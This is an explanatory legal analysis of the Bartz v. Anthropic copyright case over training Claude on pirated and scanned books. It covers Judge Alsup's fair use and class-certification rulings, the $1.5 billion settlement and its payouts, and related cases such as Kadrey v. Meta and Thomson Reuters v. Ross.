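At a hearing on 25 February 2025, Alsup gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. He allowed a motion on fair use alone, due on 27 March, but scheduled it alongside the motion for class certification (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup changes scheduling order but makes fair use summary judgment motion*, 2025). He also warned that Anthropic might forfeit the early motion if it broke an agreement on discovery that the two sides had reached shortly before the hearing. He later ruled on fair use before class certification.

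### What Anthropic conceded

Arnold & Porter, Latham & Watkins and the copyright scholar Mark Lemley of Lex Lumina represented Anthropic. In a motion filed on 27 March, Anthropic (2025) accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that the training data of at least one commercial Claude model included copies of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs therefore no longer needed to rely on Books3 lists or tests of Claude's memory to show that Anthropic had used their books.

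Anthropic also said that in 2021 it had used "Internet books datasets", meaning books it had obtained from the internet. The authors had claimed, on thin evidence, that "internet books" was a code word for pirated copies. In its motion, Anthropic neither accepted that meaning nor denied that it had used shadow libraries. It argued that the source of the books was irrelevant.

The authors' lawyer had told Alsup at a technical tutorial that the case was not about Claude's outputs. Anthropic used this to argue that the only issue was whether training on the books was itself an infringement. This framing helped Anthropic because it treated the downloads as merely a step in training.

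### The argument that training is transformative

Anthropic called its use of the books "transformative in the extreme". It first explained that, in training, it breaks text into tokens and converts them into lists of numbers, and the model repeatedly adjusts its internal values as it learns how words relate to each other. According to the motion, the finished model contains those values and no copy of the books. Anthropic said the model can be used to write code or analyse data, unlike a novel.

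The lawyers compared this with earlier cases in which courts had allowed companies to copy whole works behind the scenes:

- Google scanned millions of library books to build a search tool that showed users short snippets.
- The game company Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console.
- The company iParadigms copied student essays into a system for detecting plagiarism.

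These cases strongly support the idea that a company may copy a whole work to make something different from it. They help Anthropic less on piracy, because Google scanned books that university libraries owned, and Accolade had bought the Sega products it studied.

Anthropic also had to address *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a February 2025 ruling against a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to build a research tool. Anthropic answered that Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters and that Ross's product wasn't generative AI. Two days before Anthropic filed its motion, the judge in the music publishers' case had declined to rely on *Ross* for the same reasons.

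Anthropic addressed two of the other factors more briefly. It accepted that the authors' books were creative, but said this mattered little for a transformative use of published works. It said it had copied entire books because a model must be trained on trillions of tokens and on long texts.

### Why Anthropic thought the piracy didn't matter

Anthropic argued that courts should look at what a company does with a work and disregard any bad faith in how it got the work. It noted that the Supreme Court had twice doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use. Anthropic also argued, as Alsup summarised it in his fair use order, that the initial copies were at least "reasonably necessary" for training. On this view, if training is fair use and can't happen without a copy of the book, making that copy is fair too.

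The weak point in Anthropic's defence is the word "necessary". Anthropic needed copies of books, but not necessarily pirated ones, and it later bought and scanned millions of print books. It also hadn't shown that it used every pirated book for training. The authors argued that downloading the books was a separate infringement, whatever Anthropic did with them afterwards.

### The market for books and for licences

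On the fourth factor, Anthropic said that the only harm that counts is readers using Claude as a substitute for the authors' books. It said there was no evidence that anyone had done so, or that books written with Claude had reduced the authors' sales. The complaint had offered almost no evidence of lost sales, so this was one of Anthropic's better points.

The authors also said they had lost licence fees. Anthropic called this argument circular and said a workable licensing market could not exist. It argued that signing a million licences would take more than 2.7 years, even at 1,000 a day, and that at 100,000 tokens per book they would cover only 100 billion of the trillions of tokens it needed.

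The calculation assumes a separate licence for each book, although a publisher can license many at once. Anthropic replied that it had "broadly explored" this route, that many publishers lacked the necessary rights and that none of the plaintiffs' publishers had offered a licence. But Alsup later wrote that Tom Turvey, whom Anthropic had hired to acquire books, sent "an email or two" to major publishers and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic's argument would also give a company a stronger defence the more works it took, because licences for all of them would be harder to negotiate.

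Finally, Anthropic pointed to Claude's public benefits. The drug company Novo Nordisk, for example, had cut the time it took to produce clinical report data from 12 weeks to 10 minutes. Such benefits may justify training a model, but they have little bearing on whether Anthropic should have paid for the books.

### What the early motion cost

Because Anthropic wanted a ruling without a trial, Alsup had to resolve any real dispute about the facts in the authors' favour. For example, he assumed that the trained models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, although Anthropic denied that its models stored copies.

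Under the same rule, Alsup held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, which had the missing information and could have offered it without a court order. During discovery, Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing which data it used to train various models, but it took the document back in April 2025, while its motion was pending. It also said that it could not count all the copies it had made.

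At the hearing on 22 May, Anthropic's lawyer made the problem worse. Alsup asked about someone who pirates a book to review it. The lawyer said a research purpose doesn't entitle a person to "take any textbook you want", and that he would ask whether the person kept the copy afterwards. Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them again. The same day, Alsup said he was inclined to find that the initial copying broke the law but that the training was fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic’s AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025).

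The authors also took a risk, because they had to defend their whole theory of training five months before fact discovery was due to close and before a class had been certified. But Anthropic conceded in the early motion that it had trained on their books, and the authors kept their trial date.

Anthropic won on the question of training in June 2025, though only against the named plaintiffs. It then tried to appeal the part it had lost and asked Alsup to pause the case, which he refused to do in August. He wrote that the appeals court should have the full evidence from a trial, "rather than just the self-serving and sanitized declarations served up by Anthropic".

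## Where the two sides parted, and what the evidence and rulings showed

By June 2025 the authors' lawyers had Anthropic's internal messages, records of its datasets and sworn testimony from its staff. The two sides by then mostly agreed on what Anthropic had copied, but they disagreed about whether the law allowed it and whether three authors could sue on behalf of everyone else whose books Anthropic had taken. Judge Alsup ruled on the first question, fair use, on 23 June and on the second, class certification, on 17 July.

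### What Anthropic copied

In 2024 the authors accused Anthropic of downloading one collection of pirated books, but the record Alsup described in his fair use order was much worse for the company.

| Source | What the authors alleged in 2024 | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Anthropic copied it as part of The Pile | Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded its 196,640 books in January or February 2021 |
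| LibGen | Only that people could find the authors' books there | Mann downloaded at least five million copies in June 2021 |
| PiLiMi | Nothing | Anthropic downloaded at least two million copies in July 2022 |
| Print books | Anthropic had not bought the books it used | From 2024, Anthropic bought and scanned millions of print books |

The authors were right that Anthropic had Books3, but perhaps wrong that it came as part of The Pile. EleutherAI distributed The Pile as shuffled text, whereas most of the files Mann downloaded had names that identified the book, which suggests that he downloaded Books3 separately. Anthropic's copy contained all four books that the authors had traced to Books3 through press reports, as well as a fifth, Johnson's *The Feather Thief*.

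The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, found 22 pirated copies of six of the nine books in the amended complaint. Bartz's *The Herd* was in LibGen and PiLiMi but not Books3, and Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* was only in Books3. The three books without pirated copies, *We Were Never Here*, *The Spare Room* and *The Fishermen and the Dragon*, appeared only among the scans of bought books, which included all nine.

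Anthropic's internal messages provided evidence that it knew it was doing wrong, which the complaint had largely lacked. Alsup found that Mann knew both Books3 and LibGen were pirated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". PiLiMi was a copy of another pirate site, Z-Library. When a co-founder told colleagues in 2022 that it was ready to download, one replied "zlibrary my beloved", according to Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but kept the files. A jury could have used these messages to decide whether the infringement was wilful, but the case settled before trial.

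It is less clear which models were trained on which books. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on portions of all three pirated collections, but in the settlement Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of LibGen or PiLiMi to train any model it had released commercially. Both can be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were internal. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention Books3 or the scans, so it is also consistent with its earlier concession that at least one commercial Claude model had been trained on the plaintiffs' books.

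### Training on the books

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and weighed the four fair use factors separately for three sets of copies:

| Factor | Copies used in training | Scans of bought books | Pirated copies in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
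| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |

Judge Alsup called the use of books in training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had compared training to teaching a person to read and write, and said they should be able to refuse permission for it. Alsup thought the comparison hurt their case. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but nobody pays again each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

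The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted their creative expression and not just their facts. Alsup accepted this, since Anthropic's documents showed that it valued "good writing". But he said a person may lawfully memorise the best modern books and then imitate a blend of their styles.

Alsup found the authors' argument about necessity stronger. They argued that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books or on none at all, for example by paying staff writers to produce good examples. Alsup accepted this but held that the copying had to be only *reasonably* necessary. Because a model needs billions of words, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of books even if they made up only a small part of the training data, and any one book was about as reasonable a choice as another.

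Much of this reasoning depended on the authors' decision to leave Claude's output out of their complaint. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books, but noted that other software filtered what users saw. The authors didn't allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case". The ruling therefore offers much less protection to a company whose chatbot gives out long passages of books. Alsup said the record showed that no infringing text had reached users, but he had only the evidence the two sides gave him. Duarte and colleagues had occasionally got Claude 2.1 to continue passages from books with text close to the original.

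Alsup approved the scanning of bought books for a narrower reason. Anthropic's contractors cut up each print book, scanned it and threw away the paper, so one digital copy replaced one paper copy, and Anthropic shared neither with outsiders. Alsup held that copyright gives the authors no right to charge more for a digital edition, though they might have preferred to. They had also demanded a licence for training, but he considered buying a print copy enough to let Anthropic scan it and train on the scan.

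### The central library

The authors did not mention a library in their original complaint. After discovery, they argued that Anthropic had used the books in at least two ways, first to build a vast library and then to train particular models.

Alsup agreed. He read the original complaint as covering both training and Anthropic's "pirating copies for its library", and cited the authors' paragraph on licensing (¶ 46) and part of their infringement claim (¶ 71). This reading was generous, since the complaint never used the idea of a library, but it was defensible because the authors had sued for unauthorised copying, and a download is a copy whatever the company does with it later.

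There was strong evidence that keeping the library was a separate use from training. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever". It didn't train on every book it pirated, and it kept books even after deciding never to train on them again. Hundreds of engineers could open the files and make further copies. Alsup concluded that the library was a free substitute for one Anthropic could have paid for, and later did, and that the pirated copies displaced sales "copy for copy".

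Judge Alsup said the cases Anthropic relied on were different because Google and Accolade had both started from lawful copies, and Google had immediately put each copy to a permitted use. He also said that fair use depends on what a company does with a copy, so Anthropic's bad faith was not the reason it lost, though bad faith would matter later in deciding wilfulness.

Alsup went further and doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training at once and then deleted it. He said his decision didn't depend on this point, and other judges may not follow him. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit over Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria assessed the downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training. Alsup's narrower ground, that Anthropic kept a general-purpose library, is harder to challenge, but another company could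 more easily avoid it by not keeping such a library.

Alsup denied Anthropic's request for judgment on the pirated copies. He sent the question of liability for them to trial instead of ruling against the company, because the authors hadn't asked for a ruling in their own favour. In July he wrote that his order made Anthropic's liability for all the pirated copies clear. He was more cautious in October, when he gave the settlement preliminary approval, and said that the authors had a strong case on the downloading but that "success is not assured".

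### Competition from machine-written books

The authors' broadest objection was that AI would flood the market with cheap competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but held that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against competition. He compared the argument to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce more competing works. On lost licence fees, he accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Act doesn't entitle authors to it.

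Two days later, Chhabria, of the same court as Alsup, took the opposite view of dilution. He decided *Kadrey* for Meta in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), but he thought dilution could defeat a fair use defence. He wrote, as quoted by Legal Newsline, that no other use "has anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". This is a good answer to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because a pupil who learns to write well may still need years to finish a book, while Tim Boucher, the authors' own example, made 97 with AI in less than a year.

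Chhabria expected the harm to vary between writers. AI-generated books might not affect well-known authors' sales, but they could stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). The authors who sued Meta had not raised this in their complaint or their motion for summary judgment. They "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", according to the order, as quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, records that without such evidence the factors on balance favoured fair use.

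Bartz, Graeber and Johnson had pleaded dilution at length, but their judge considered it legally irrelevant. Chhabria would have taken the argument seriously, but they might still have lost before him, because he wanted proof of market harm and their complaint contained almost none. Neither judge's view binds the other judges of their court, so the question remained open for the Ninth Circuit.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build an AI research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

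Commentators dispute how far the ruling reaches. The judges stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision is bad news for AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use. The decision does not bind courts in California. It is also an awkward precedent for dilution, because Ross built a direct rival to Thomson Reuters' search tool, whereas dilution comes from many new works that need not replace any particular book.

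### Why the class left out Books3

The authors' lawyers asked Alsup to certify one class for pirated books and another for scanned books. They proposed two versions of the pirated-books class, one based on Books3 and the other on LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup certified only the LibGen and PiLiMi version. He refused to certify the scanned-books class mainly because he had already ruled that the scanning and training were fair use.

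The proposed Books3 class failed because its books were hard to identify. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues that listed each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN, the standard number for an edition. They also listed a hash for each file, a short code computed from its contents that lets anyone check that a file is the one listed. Anthropic had downloaded and used the catalogues. The lawyers could use an ISBN to find the copyright registration, and the registration to find the likely owner.

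Books3 identified its books only by filename. Some filenames gave a title and author, but the file containing *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise* was called just "math". Books3 also had 1,284 empty files and about 3,750 that held only part of a book. Together these made up less than 3 per cent of the collection, but Alsup was concerned about the combination of faulty files and poor labels. The plaintiffs' expert had no convincing way to sort out these problems quickly, and Alsup didn't want the owners of books in LibGen and PiLiMi to wait.

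The class action therefore no longer covered Books3, the collection at the centre of the original complaint. Someone whose book Anthropic took only from Books3 gets nothing from the settlement, but has not given up the right to sue.

The complaint had linked only one of Johnson's books, *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, to Books3, and that book was in neither of the other two collections. He had a place in the class only through *The Feather Thief*, which belonged to his company, MJ + KJ, Inc. Bartz's books also belonged to her company. Both writers had transferred any remaining rights to their companies during the case, and Alsup held that this made the writers themselves inadequate representatives.

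Alsup appointed the two companies and Graeber instead. If the authors had not added the companies in December 2024, Graeber might have been the only representative left. The omission could probably have been fixed, since Alsup noted that an author who controls such a company can sue in its name or transfer the rights back. But the deadline for amendments had passed, and Anthropic would have had another argument against the class.

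Anthropic also objected that errors in the catalogues and disputes over ownership would make a class trial unmanageable. Alsup disagreed because Anthropic's expert wouldn't estimate whether errors affected more than 1 per cent of the LibGen catalogue, and because he thought authors and publishers, who do business together, would usually work out how to share the money. Anthropic warned of "ruinous" damages of $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Alsup replied that the Ninth Circuit doesn't allow judges to refuse a class because the defendant might owe too much.

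### The stakes and the settlement

The final list has 482,460 books, far fewer than five million, because many pirated files were duplicates and the class covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. At $750 to $150,000 per book, damages could still have ranged from about $362 million to about $72 billion. Unless a jury found wilful infringement, it could have awarded at most $30,000 per book, or about $14.5 billion in total.

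The $1.5 billion settlement is about $3,100 per book before fees, roughly four times the statutory minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Some class members objected that this was too little. Given the internal messages, a jury could well have awarded more. But the authors could also have lost everything, because Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification and the request was still pending when they settled. Without a class, most owners would have had little reason to sue over a single book. Judge Martínez-Olguín rejected the objections when she approved the settlement in July 2026.

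In return for the money, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, copying and training, but only for books on the list. They kept any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic also agreed to destroy its pirated copies of their books. Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources, but Martínez-Olguín held that these demands went beyond the settlement.

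According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, owners could expect about 70 per cent of each award in the first payment and the rest after Anthropic's final deposit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported that the first payments started in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 per book for nearly 450,000 books. By default, an author splits that equally with the publisher, while a self-published author keeps all of it. On 7 December the publisher Bloomsbury said that it had received £7.2 million as its first payment (EconoTimes, *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*, 2026).

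The sum implies a full award of around $3,150 per book after lawyers' fees. That is still slightly more than an equal share of the whole $1.5 billion, probably because nobody claimed some of the books, which left more for the rest.

### The authors who opted out

The 350 valid opt-out requests that arrived on time covered 1,802 books, less than 0.4 per cent of the list. Judge Martínez-Olguín accepted two late requests, one from a writer in Mexico who had suffered a stroke and one from her nephew, who was also her co-author. The judge refused several others, including one from an entertainment lawyer who had received a notice before he asked to opt out.

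In December 2025, before the deadline of 9 February 2026, John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, and five other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies over pirated books. They chose not to bring a class action so that they could seek damages individually for their own books.

Writers who opted out could win far more than class members, or get nothing. Their 1,802 books would have earned about $5.6 million before fees under the settlement, while the maximum statutory damages would be about $270 million. Alsup's fair use ruling doesn't bind these writers, so they can argue again that training infringes copyright, and Anthropic can argue again that its downloads were fair use.
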